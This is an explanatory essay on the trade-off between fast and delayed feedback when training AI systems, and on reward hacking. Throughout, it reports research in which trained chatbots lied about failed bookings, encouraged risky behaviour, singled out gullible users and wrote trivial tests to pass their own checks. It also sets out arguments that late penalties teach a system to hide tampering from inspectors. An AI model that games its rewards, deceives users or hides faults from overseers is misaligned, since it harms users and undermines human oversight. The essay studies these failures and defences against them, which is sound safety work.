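# Trading feedback delay against gaming when AI systems are trained on long-term outcomes

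## Early signals, late signals and gaming: the basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a person or a program gives the action a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Companies train chatbots, recommenders and coding assistants this way, and the designers have to decide when to take the score. A click or a star rating comes within seconds. It takes a month to find out whether a user came back the next month, and it can take longer to find out whether a piece of code was any good. Early scores are plentiful, but a system can often get high ones with work that only looks good. Late scores can expose such work, but they make training slower and noisier and open some new ways to cheat.

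### How a reward changes behaviour

The policy is the part of the system that chooses actions. It is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives each possible action a probability. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the last.

Policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, let the policy act with some randomness so that it tries different actions in similar situations. Each action receives a single number as its reward. For every action tried, the algorithm computes the small change to the network that would make that action more likely, multiplies the change by the reward, and applies the average of the results. This makes well-rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The process then repeats with the updated policy.

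*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025), a post from the makers of the code editor Cursor, gives a simple example. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. Suppose the company wants it to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The company can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the policy towards showing suggestions above that threshold and withholding those below it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion. The simple formula rewards correctness only in so far as users accept correct code more often.

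Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what internal objectives, if any, the model forms. A system can therefore end up cheating on its score without any intent to cheat.

### Why the reward is nearly always a proxy

A software company wants a coding assistant to produce, roughly, code that works and that its staff find acceptable, but nobody can measure that directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe. Designers therefore train on a proxy, a measurable signal that stands in for the value they care about. The proxy may come from human ratings, another AI model's ratings or an automatic check such as a test suite. Human raters tend to approve of an authoritative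 tone, an AI judge passes on its own blind spots, and a test suite checks the final result but ignores how the system got there.

Gaming, or reward hacking, happens when an AI system learns during training to exploit those weaknesses. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), defines it as achieving high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. That last condition matters because a designer who has not looked closely may be pleased with the high score.

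Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there is some pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. In one example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. A robot that switches from those two rooms to the attic therefore raises its score but leaves the owner worse off. If the proxy counted both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal would be possible.

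That escape is fragile. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may also randomise among its options, so that every possible policy is allowed, a reversal always exists unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The theorem shows that a reversal exists somewhere, not that training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. Still, it applies to late signals as much as early ones. A reading taken after three months, or after any longer wait, is still a proxy, although waiting can close particular gaps between it and the value.

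Researchers in the field have discussed this difficulty since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper observed that a designer would like to reward a system by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours, but has time only for quick signals that "don't perfectly track what we care about".

### One edit, read three times

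For example, a company might have a coding assistant that edits its software on request. The company could score each edit by whether the user accepts it, which it would know after about a minute. It could check after a week whether the edit is still in the codebase (all of the company's source code). Or it could wait three months and see whether the edit has caused a failure.

In a hypothetical example, a payroll program crashes whenever an employee's record lacks a tax code, and a user asks the assistant to stop the crash. A good edit would catch the missing code and flag the record for someone to fix. A bad edit would make the program ignore the error and pay those employees the wrong amount.

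After one minute the two edits look the same. The user runs the program, sees no crash and accepts. Acceptance at this point misses any problem the user doesn't check for in that minute, so a model can game it by hiding the symptom, attaching a confident explanation, or making edits so small that nobody would bother to refuse them. GitHub's *The road to better completions* recounts that its assistant Copilot was originally built to get the highest possible acceptance rate, but the team realised this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and then keep, because some accepted code is removed soon afterwards. Acceptance also depends on things unrelated to the edit's quality, such as how rushed the user is, how well they know the program and whether they read the edit.

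Within a week, colleagues have had a chance to review the change, and other people have worked in the same files. One of them may spot the ignored error and replace it. But this company runs its payroll monthly, so the faulty line has probably not affected anyone's pay yet. The one-week signal misses faults that have not had a chance to appear. It also penalizes good edits that the team replaced because its plans changed. A system could game the signal by putting new code in files that nobody opens, or by tangling it with the surrounding code so that removing it looks risky.

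Other factors strongly affect whether code survives, and researchers have measured some of them. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an analysis of 648,959 lines of code in 215 open-source projects, found that a file's size and recent changes are better predictors of whether someone will modify an AI agent's code than the code itself is. Measured survival also depends on what counts as survival, such as whether a line has survived if a colleague moves it to another file or renames a variable in it. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), argues that such measurement choices determine the conclusion.

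Within three months the payroll has run about three times. Employees have complained, and with luck an engineer has traced the wrong payslips to the edit. This is the first reading on which the two edits reliably get different scores, and only if someone does the tracing. It misses harm that takes longer than three months, such as code that grows steadily harder to maintain. It also misses benefit, since an edit that does nothing gets a perfect mark. The easiest way to game a penalty for failures is therefore to attempt less. Something similar has happened on a much shorter feedback loop. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's coding agent learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it never wrote drew no penalty. This reading is also subject to the most outside influences. Whether an edit counts as having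 caused a failure depends on how many people use the program, how good the company's monitoring is, what colleagues changed later and which outside software libraries changed.

### Lag and horizon

"Delay" can mean two things in this subject, and arguments about one often get mistaken for arguments about the other.

Lag is the time between an action and the reading of the signal that scores it. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a medical treatment whose result becomes known only when the patient returns to the clinic. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) formalizes lag as a delay dᵏ, where the learner sees the results of episode k only at the end of episode k + dᵏ. The delay affects what the learner knows and when, but not how the policy carries out the task. It is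 separate from the number of steps in an episode, H, and either can be large while the other is small.

The optimization horizon is how far into the future rewards count when the algorithm reinforces an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step i gets credit for its own reward and for a discounted share of every reward after it:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the horizon is one step.

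A short task can have a very long lag. The payroll edit is a single action, so its horizon is one step even if the company scores it three months later. The same is true of Farquhar and colleagues' method, which rewards each step by an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. The horizon stays at one step even if, as they note is possible, reaching that judgement takes a prediction market or an entire research project.

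Conversely, an automatic judge could score each step of a sixty-step repair job within a second. The lag is then negligible, but the horizon still depends on how the training algorithm uses the scores. If it adds up the scores of all later steps when it reinforces an early one, the horizon is the whole job. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments isolate this difference. Their ordinary and short-horizon systems received the same step-by-step scores, and the training differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. The horizon matters because a long one allows multi-step reward hacking, which is gaming that needs at least two steps, none of which earns the reward alone.

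The separation is less clean in a real codebase, because a three-month reading depends on everything that happened in those three months, including the same assistant's later edits to the same files. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes between the unit that a designer chooses to call an episode and the span of consequences that training actually responds to. Its example is a game in which each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designer calls each day a separate episode. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020), simple policy gradient agents learned to take the point. But some agents trained with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm was set to ignore rewards from later episodes. So treating every edit as its own episode does not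 guarantee that training ignores how one edit affects the next.

### Noise, credit and surrogates

Noise is variation in a reading that is unrelated to the quality of the action. The noise from rushed or careless users averages out over enough edits, whereas gaming gets worse with more training because the policy gets better at exploiting flaws in the reading. The same outside influence can cause noise or gaming. If the assistant can't choose which file it edits, the file's effect on whether the code survives is noise. If it can choose where to put new code, it can earn reward by picking files that are rarely changed.

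Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. It is hardest when the reward is sparse, coming only at the end of an episode, and easier when it is dense, coming at many points along the way. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a setup in which agents repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. The simplest algorithms assign the final reward equally to every part of the attempt, so if it fails, a wrong command at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct ones after it. When the outcome is measured after three months, someone must first establish which of several hundred edits, by the assistant and by people, broke the payroll, and only then which step of that edit was at fault.

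One way to avoid the wait is to use a surrogate, an early measurement or combination of measurements that predicts the late outcome. Amodei and colleagues described the idea for a cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation. The robot could learn that asking "is the room clean?" approximates the evaluation well, and later that checking for visible dirt is even easier and nearly as useful. The software company could similarly take old edits whose three-month outcomes it already knows and fit a model that predicts failure from acceptance, test results and first-week survival. But a surrogate is also a proxy. It predicted the late outcome for an older policy's edits, and may stop doing so once a new policy is trained on it.

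The harm from waiting for feedback depends on how fast the rest of the process moves. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a new version of Cursor Tab and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Running around the clock at that pace would allow at least 84 rounds of training in a week and more than a thousand in three months. Training can continue in the meantime because readings on older edits keep coming in, but each of them describes a policy that the company replaced long ago, and the basic policy gradient calculation is valid only for data from the policy it is improving. The benefit of waiting builds up much less evenly than the delay. In the payroll case, nearly all the information about the edit comes on the day the payroll runs, with almost none on most days between the first week and the end of the month.

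## Why a judgement made after the outcome is harder to fool

A user who rates the coding assistant's edit before the payroll runs is predicting whether people will get the right pay. That prediction depends partly on what the assistant told the user, so the assistant can get a better rating either by writing a better edit or by making the user more optimistic about a bad one. After the payroll runs, the user can judge the edit by the payslips it produced, which the assistant's explanation can't change.

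*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this difference with a training method meant to fix a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings. The rater usually judges a conversation as soon as it ends, but the value of advice mostly depends on what happens after the user acts on it. The rater therefore has to guess, and much of the information behind that guess came from the chatbot.

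### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define two quantities that differ in one term. EU(s, z) is the user's expected utility, or how well things will turn out for them on average, when the world is in state s and the user is in state of mind z. In a shop, s includes the facts about the products and z includes what the customer believes after talking to the chatbot.

- Foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from **the user's beliefs**
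- Hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from **a world model**

A world model is anything that predicts how events turn out, such as a second language model. Both formulas include the state of mind z because the customer's beliefs still determine what they buy. A false claim can still sell a television, but under the second formula it doesn't affect what the television turns out to be.

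Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the only set in the shop isn't 8K. A suitable purchase counts as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and leaving with nothing as 0. An honest chatbot earns 0. If a chatbot claims the set is 8K, and the customer is 90% sure of it, buys the set and rates the service on the spot, the chatbot earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the customer rates the service after switching the television on, the same lie earns −1.

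The outcome can be simulated, as long as the conversation is left out of the world model's prompt, as Liang and colleagues suggest. Suppose the world model is poor and gives the set a 30% chance of being 8K. The lie then gets an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is inaccurate but still lower than the reward for honesty. More persuasive wording can't change the 30%. If the conversation were in the prompt, the chatbot's claim might raise that probability enough for lying to be rewarded again.

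An independent prediction can still be wrong. If the world model had put the chance at 60%, the lie would have earned 0.2, more than honesty. The chatbot can't cause such errors by what it says, but with enough training it could learn which products the world model overrates and promote those.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how much of the aftermath an evaluator needs to see. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and γ is the discount factor. When the evaluator compares two policies, the unseen part can distort the comparison by at most

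γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 when N is 0, about 3.1 when N is 10 and about 0.05 when N is 50. With γ = 0.99, it falls only from 99 to about 60 as N rises from 0 to 50, so the guarantee is weak when distant consequences matter a lot. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator reads the visible consequences correctly, apart from random error. The optimization horizon is separate from N and can stay at one step however large N is.

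### Simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot sees all the facts. The customer has one absolute requirement but can't see the features, and sees the prices only in some cases.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. The larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. In each comparison, a customer dealt with two competing services and picked the better one. Under immediate feedback, the customer picked without knowing how the choice had turned out. Under "partial hindsight", the customer first received limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product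 met the requirement.

The experiments used two main training algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) fits a reward model to the comparisons, then uses it to score new answers the chatbot produces during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model.

To measure how well customers really did, Liang and colleagues scored each visit as follows:

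- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the purchase failed the requirement
- the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, if the purchase met it

In one case the customer needed an 8K television. Option A was 8K and cost $1,860, option B cost $1,010 with no resolution given, and option C was 8K and cost $1,438. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B was the cheapest 8K set, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

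Across the shopping tests, Llama-2-7B trained with PPO on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Only a wrong purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that failed their requirement. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. DPO's utility was −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with partial hindsight. Under immediate feedback, PPO did significantly more damage than DPO, plausibly because PPO lets the chatbot keep trying new answers while a flawed reward scores them.

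A utility of 0.18 is a big improvement but only a little better than buying nothing, partly because sometimes none of the three products qualifies, so even a perfect adviser would average less than 1. Partial hindsight also misses some bad advice. In another case, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, when a $770 model had them too. A buyer who learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain.

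PPO still reached a utility of 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model simulated the outcomes in place of the 70B model, so the quality of the world model mattered less than one might expect. The restaurant and course tests showed the same pattern as the shopping tests. Training also had some effect on other tasks. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, Llama-3-8B scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after shopping training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after the hindsight version. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the models that Liang and colleagues had trained with ordinary RLHF and found that they had become systematically more indifferent to the truth.

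### Two hundred people, five minutes each

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

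| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two chatbots by ratings given before the outcome would have seen a tie, or a slight lead for the one that misled its customers. Among people who used that chatbot, unlike those who used the other, the immediate rating had no significant correlation with how well they actually did.

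This is good evidence that telling people the outcome changes their ratings, and that training on such ratings can produce a more honest chatbot. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of waiting. Participants read the outcome on a screen, and the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. Nobody used a television for three months, forgot what the chatbot had told them or changed their mind about what they wanted. Each person made one hypothetical purchase, and a single fact determined whether it was a good one. An early version of *RLHS* described its theory in terms of the benefit of "simply delaying human feedback", but no experiment in the paper delays feedback by more than a few minutes. Liang and colleagues published the work at a conference in July 2026, and the abstract lists the same three settings and still describes simulated outcomes.

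The training feedback was simulated too. To check it, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of shops, and the majority agreed with Llama-3.1-70B on all ten. But these people chose straight after the conversations, so their agreement is weak evidence of how real customers would rate a purchase in hindsight.

The delay itself may contribute little to this benefit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that, on question-answering and programming tasks, models trained on an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or fell, and evaluators' mistaken approvals increased much less than under the imperfect reward. This protection required no waiting because the researchers already had the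 answers. It came from a score that didn't depend on what the evaluator believed. Waiting is one way to get such a score, and often the only way when nobody knows the answer in advance.

### What chatbots learn from immediate ratings

A misleading shopping assistant is fairly mild. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when users rate more personal conversations in the moment. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests, and trained it in four settings:

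- **Therapy talk.** A user describes a problem such as drinking, theft or anger. The chatbot learned to encourage the behaviour.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a reservation, and the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to act as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Action advice.** A user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping medication, then decides and reports back. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
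- **Politics.** A user asks for an opinion in words that give away their own. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the view.

Language models again played the users, scoring each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm that learns from good and bad examples without needing them in pairs. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

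At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. So Williams and colleagues made only a small share of therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and gave the chatbot notes on each user's character. Even when 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to pick them out and treated the others normally. In one test a chef confessed to shouting at his staff and his wife. The chatbot offered to help him understand his anger when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

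Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this, with limited success. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give its makers false confidence. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and steered users away from booking instead. It told one user who was considering a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and when only 2% of users were gameable they were the same as before training.

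The settings were partly rigged, since the booking tool always failed and risky choices always led to a pleasant experience. Williams and colleagues reply that the 2% result makes realism less important, because a few gameable users are enough for the problem to arise. That seems right if the chatbot can tell who those users are. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable but the clues were subtler, the chatbot sometimes had a little more trouble identifying them.

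*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended the work to 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It used three of the four settings, made half the users gameable, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest. Larger models did less of this extra harm in therapy talk (a correlation of −0.84 between size and extra harm), but more in action advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72). Telling the action-advice chatbot that it was a therapist broke the link between size and harm.

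Safety training explains the good result in therapy talk better than size does. When Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had never had safety training, both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The reward never required harm, since a chatbot in the therapy and advice settings could also raise its score by asking the user questions. Immediate ratings therefore leave room for gaming, but whether a model learns to game them depends on the model and the setting, and its behaviour before training predicts this poorly. Three of the models initially showed no difference between the two kinds of user, yet one of them ended up worse than much smaller models. The ratings were also simulated, and a second AI judge often disagreed with the first about the same replies.

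### Does the truth come out in time?

Two more arguments for late ratings are that hidden defects have time to appear and that a false impression is harder to keep up for a month than for a minute. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Eshuijs and colleagues trained on ratings given weeks later, but the four settings are useful for thinking through these arguments.

Waiting exposes a defect only if the defect causes something that the user notices and can trace back to the chatbot. A user given a fake restaurant booking turns up, finds no table and knows that the chatbot was responsible. Williams and colleagues expect that users would eventually discover most such lies. But a user whom the chatbot talked out of going to a film festival stays at home and never learns that the booking tool was broken. Political flattery may never have an effect that the user notices and traces back, in which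 case a rating a year later would be no better than one today.

The action-advice setting is worse because a short wait before the rating made gaming easier. In one example, an organ transplant patient asks about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents rejection. The chatbot encourages it, and the patient skips the dose and reports feeling liberated. Good experiences like this could raise the user's later ratings in the same conversation, so training rewarded the chatbot for getting people to take the risk. By then the user had seen how skipping the dose felt, but not how it affected their health. Many harmful choices feel good at first, and for those a rating after a day could be more misleading than one given before the user acts.

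Suppose a user with a false impression has a one-in-five chance each week of running into evidence against it, independent of other weeks. Then 41% of users would still be fooled after four weeks and about 5% after thirteen. The independence assumption is the weak point, because people who are convinced of something may stop looking for evidence against it, or explain it away when they find it. The weekly chance then drops towards zero, and waiting does very little to correct the impression.

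Some evidence on this comes from real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the chatbot Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that users gave these conversations more thumbs-up than average, but that approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values as a result. In roughly 50 cases, for example, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many came back with remarks such as "I regretted it instantly".

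False beliefs were the exception, because users who had adopted one and apparently acted on it continued to rate the conversations favourably. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people came to believe in things like coordinated surveillance by police or intelligence agencies. Some lost money or damaged relationships, but most still expressed belief rather than regret.

The comparison is rough because it uses different conversations instead of following the same person from before an outcome to after it. People choose whether to leave a rating, so very good and very bad conversations are probably overrepresented. The researchers also had to infer from the chat what users had done, and could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Still, the comparison involved real people facing real consequences, which none of the training experiments did.

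The false-belief cases are a serious problem for the idea that judging by outcomes avoids relying on the evaluator's beliefs. Bad consequences had already occurred, but people interpreted them through a belief the chatbot had helped create. A chatbot that stays in contact can keep supplying such interpretations for as long as the designer waits. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise the related objection that hindsight feedback can reward a system for earlier steps that set up a good-looking result.

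## How a longer horizon gives the system new ways to game

Suppose the three-month check works as intended. An engineer traces the wrong payslips to the assistant's edit, the company penalizes that edit in training, and similar edits become rarer. But the assistant could avoid the penalty equally well by no longer hiding errors or by hiding them where no engineer will trace them within three months.

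Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), argued in a 2022 comment on the forum LessWrong that training a system on reports of the faults people find could shift its bad behaviour towards faults they don't find. This could happen even if the reports were prompt, accurate and covered every fault people found, because they would still leave out the faults people missed.

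### What a late penalty can teach

In Christiano's example, an AI writes software for a business. It has learned a lot about code, servers and users from quick feedback, but it has no special talent for long-term planning. The company can train it on process, by reading the code, asking for the reasons behind it and judging both without running the code. Or it can train on outcomes, by running the code, measuring how much computing power it uses and reading what users report in the first hour. Christiano expects companies to drift towards outcomes, because running an engineer's code is a very good way to evaluate it, and reviewers can tell less from reading the code when the engineer is better.

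Outcome scores also reward tampering with the measurements behind them, for example by altering logs or faking user reports. Christiano "wildly" guessed that there was a 40% chance tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

The delay enters when the company tries to fix the problem. Weeks later, it notices that customers aren't returning or that the resource figures were false, so it labels those incidents as bad and trains on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that people later catch. In the second case, the company wanted help with a short task and now has a system that works to avoid detection for weeks. The company can lengthen its checks and train again, but each round removes only the tampering that someone found. Christiano fears that the process ends with failures too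 large for anyone to correct.

Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples without learning the pattern behind them. The same thing can happen without any training on the incidents, if the company just picks the systems with the best long-run records. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidate systems, ten never tamper, five tamper only when nobody will ever find out, and 85 tamper whenever it raises the immediate score. Late checks expose the 85, and the company drops them. Visible tampering falls to zero, but the systems that tamper only when nobody will ever find out go from 5% of the candidates to a third of the systems in use.

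Training favours whichever scores higher, honesty or better concealment. Say an edit earns 1 if nobody traces a fault to it within three months, and −1 otherwise. On a difficult program, honest edits have a real fault a fifth of the time and engineers always find it, so honesty averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Crude concealment that engineers see through 80% of the time averages −0.6, so training removes it. Concealment that they see through only 10% of the time averages 0.8 and beats honesty. On an easy program, where honest edits almost never fail, honesty averages close to 1 and concealment gains nothing. So the argument is strongest for work the system can't yet do reliably, which is also the work where a company most wants to know the real outcome.

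### Would people notice?

Ben Edelman, who co-wrote the post under discussion, objected that the story needs people to ignore the danger it describes. Edelman thought it sounded very hard, even for a superhuman AI, to cover up tampering almost without fail, so people would see some of the damage and be alarmed. Edelman allowed that everyone might accept the concern while companies carried on because rivals would otherwise overtake them, but doubted this for the same reason, since leaders would have to believe that the tampering wasn't hurting their own profits.

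In reply, Christiano conceded that tampering would probably cost companies money, and that AI systems wouldn't be very good at it until training made them better at it. But when a problem is common enough to hurt profits, a company can often make it disappear quickly by fine-tuning the system (training it further on a small set of examples), and this can teach the system to conceal its tampering. So incidents that slip through and alarm people don't settle the matter, because they also provide examples for the next patch. Christiano thought companies would probably adopt an easy technical solution if one existed. Without one, they would be under strong pressure to patch, and the teams most willing to do so would get ahead.

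The two also disagreed about who would be harmed. Edelman compared a misbehaving AI to a dishonest employee, who harms the employer and so gives the employer a strong reason to act. In another reply to Edelman, most of the harm falls on society. AI systems in that scenario commit something like accounting fraud, companies train away the fraud they can see, and regulators then require everyone to use the same training method. Incidents fall everywhere, but nobody can tell whether the systems have become honest or better at hiding fraud.

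Neither side had experimental evidence, and Christiano described a good outcome as quite likely. *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, a post based on a conversation with Christiano, suggests that developers could check by giving a model a chance to earn reward through misbehavior. A model whose only goal is a high score should take the chance. The test works only if the developers haven't already trained the model against that kind of test, so the post also recommends auditing the training history. It further recommends that developers sometimes respond to an incident by starting again with a more principled method, because training against the incident would destroy the evidence.

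### Schemes that need several steps

A system can also exploit a long wait without hiding anything from later inspectors if training credits early actions with rewards that arrive much later. Suppose the coding assistant writes the tests for the payroll program in January and edits the program in February. Weak tests earn no reward in January, but in February they let the assistant pass with a careless edit that would fail good tests. If the February reward counts towards the January action, training makes weak tests more likely, which is an example of multi-step reward hacking.

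Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons why people find multi-step schemes harder to detect than a single bad action. There are far more possible sequences than single actions. Early steps can weaken the checks on later ones. A long sequence can also lead to situations that no human has seen before, where a reviewer's experience is of little use. They give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game between the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The score in Go is exactly right, so a strategy that wins is good even if nobody understands it. When the reward is imperfect, such a strategy may be winning only because the reward is wrong.

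Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), leaves the detection problem unsolved and tries to prevent training from discovering such strategies. When an agent takes an action at step i, training can try to maximise any of the following:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …
- Myopic training: rᵢ
- MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the foresight approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Purely myopic training would give the assistant no reason to write tests, since tests earn no reward by themselves. With approval, it writes them because the overseer can see that they will be useful. The agent can still carry out long plans, but the planning has to make sense to the overseer. The overseer may be a person, a formula or another AI model, but the approval must not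 depend on what actually happens after the action.

Theorem 3.1 of the paper makes the difference precise. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this is true exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that the objective counts. Under ordinary training, such a path exists for every later reward:

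aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

The action aᵢ changes the state sᵢ, which changes the next state, and so on to the reward rⱼ at step j. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, actions still have these effects, but the objective for action i doesn't count rⱼ, so the agent has an incentive to control only the state that the action produces, the immediate reward and the approval of that action.

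So the January action gets no extra reward for making February's tests easier to pass. It can still get more reward by misleading the overseer about the January work, because the overseer's approval of that work counts toward the reward. The theorem describes only what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue a multi-step scheme for reasons that training never reinforced.

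### Easy tests and a blocked camera

To try this out, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short programming problems. Gemini first wrote ten tests for a problem, and another language model scored them for correctness. Gemini then wrote a program and was scored on the share of its own tests that the program passed. The test score counted a tenth as much as the program score. Neither score measured whether the tests covered the problem.

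Suppose the test-writing step earns a reward of 0.1 whichever tests it writes, and the episode also earns the fraction of tests the program passes. With varied tests, the program passes 60%, for a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. With ten trivial tests, it passes them all, for a total of 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the whole total, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 in both cases, so it favours neither kind of test.

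Ordinary training did produce trivial tests. One problem was to write a function that shortens each run of repeated items in a list to a single item. The model's tests checked that an empty list stays empty, and its program returned an empty list for every input. Its measured returns were high, but it did poorly on separate, high-quality tests it never saw. Across ten training runs of each kind, the MONA version had lower measured returns but did better on those tests. Both versions tried trivial tests during training, but only the ordinary one learned to rely on them.

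A company that looked only at the measured return would have chosen the wrong model. The comparison is clean because only the horizon differed, but the prompt was odd. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways. MONA also did not reward thorough tests. It presumably left the model's existing habits in place, which were good enough.

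In another experiment, ordinary training produced a loan-assessment model whose decisions depended on applicants' nationality, even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. Training with MONA did not produce such a model.

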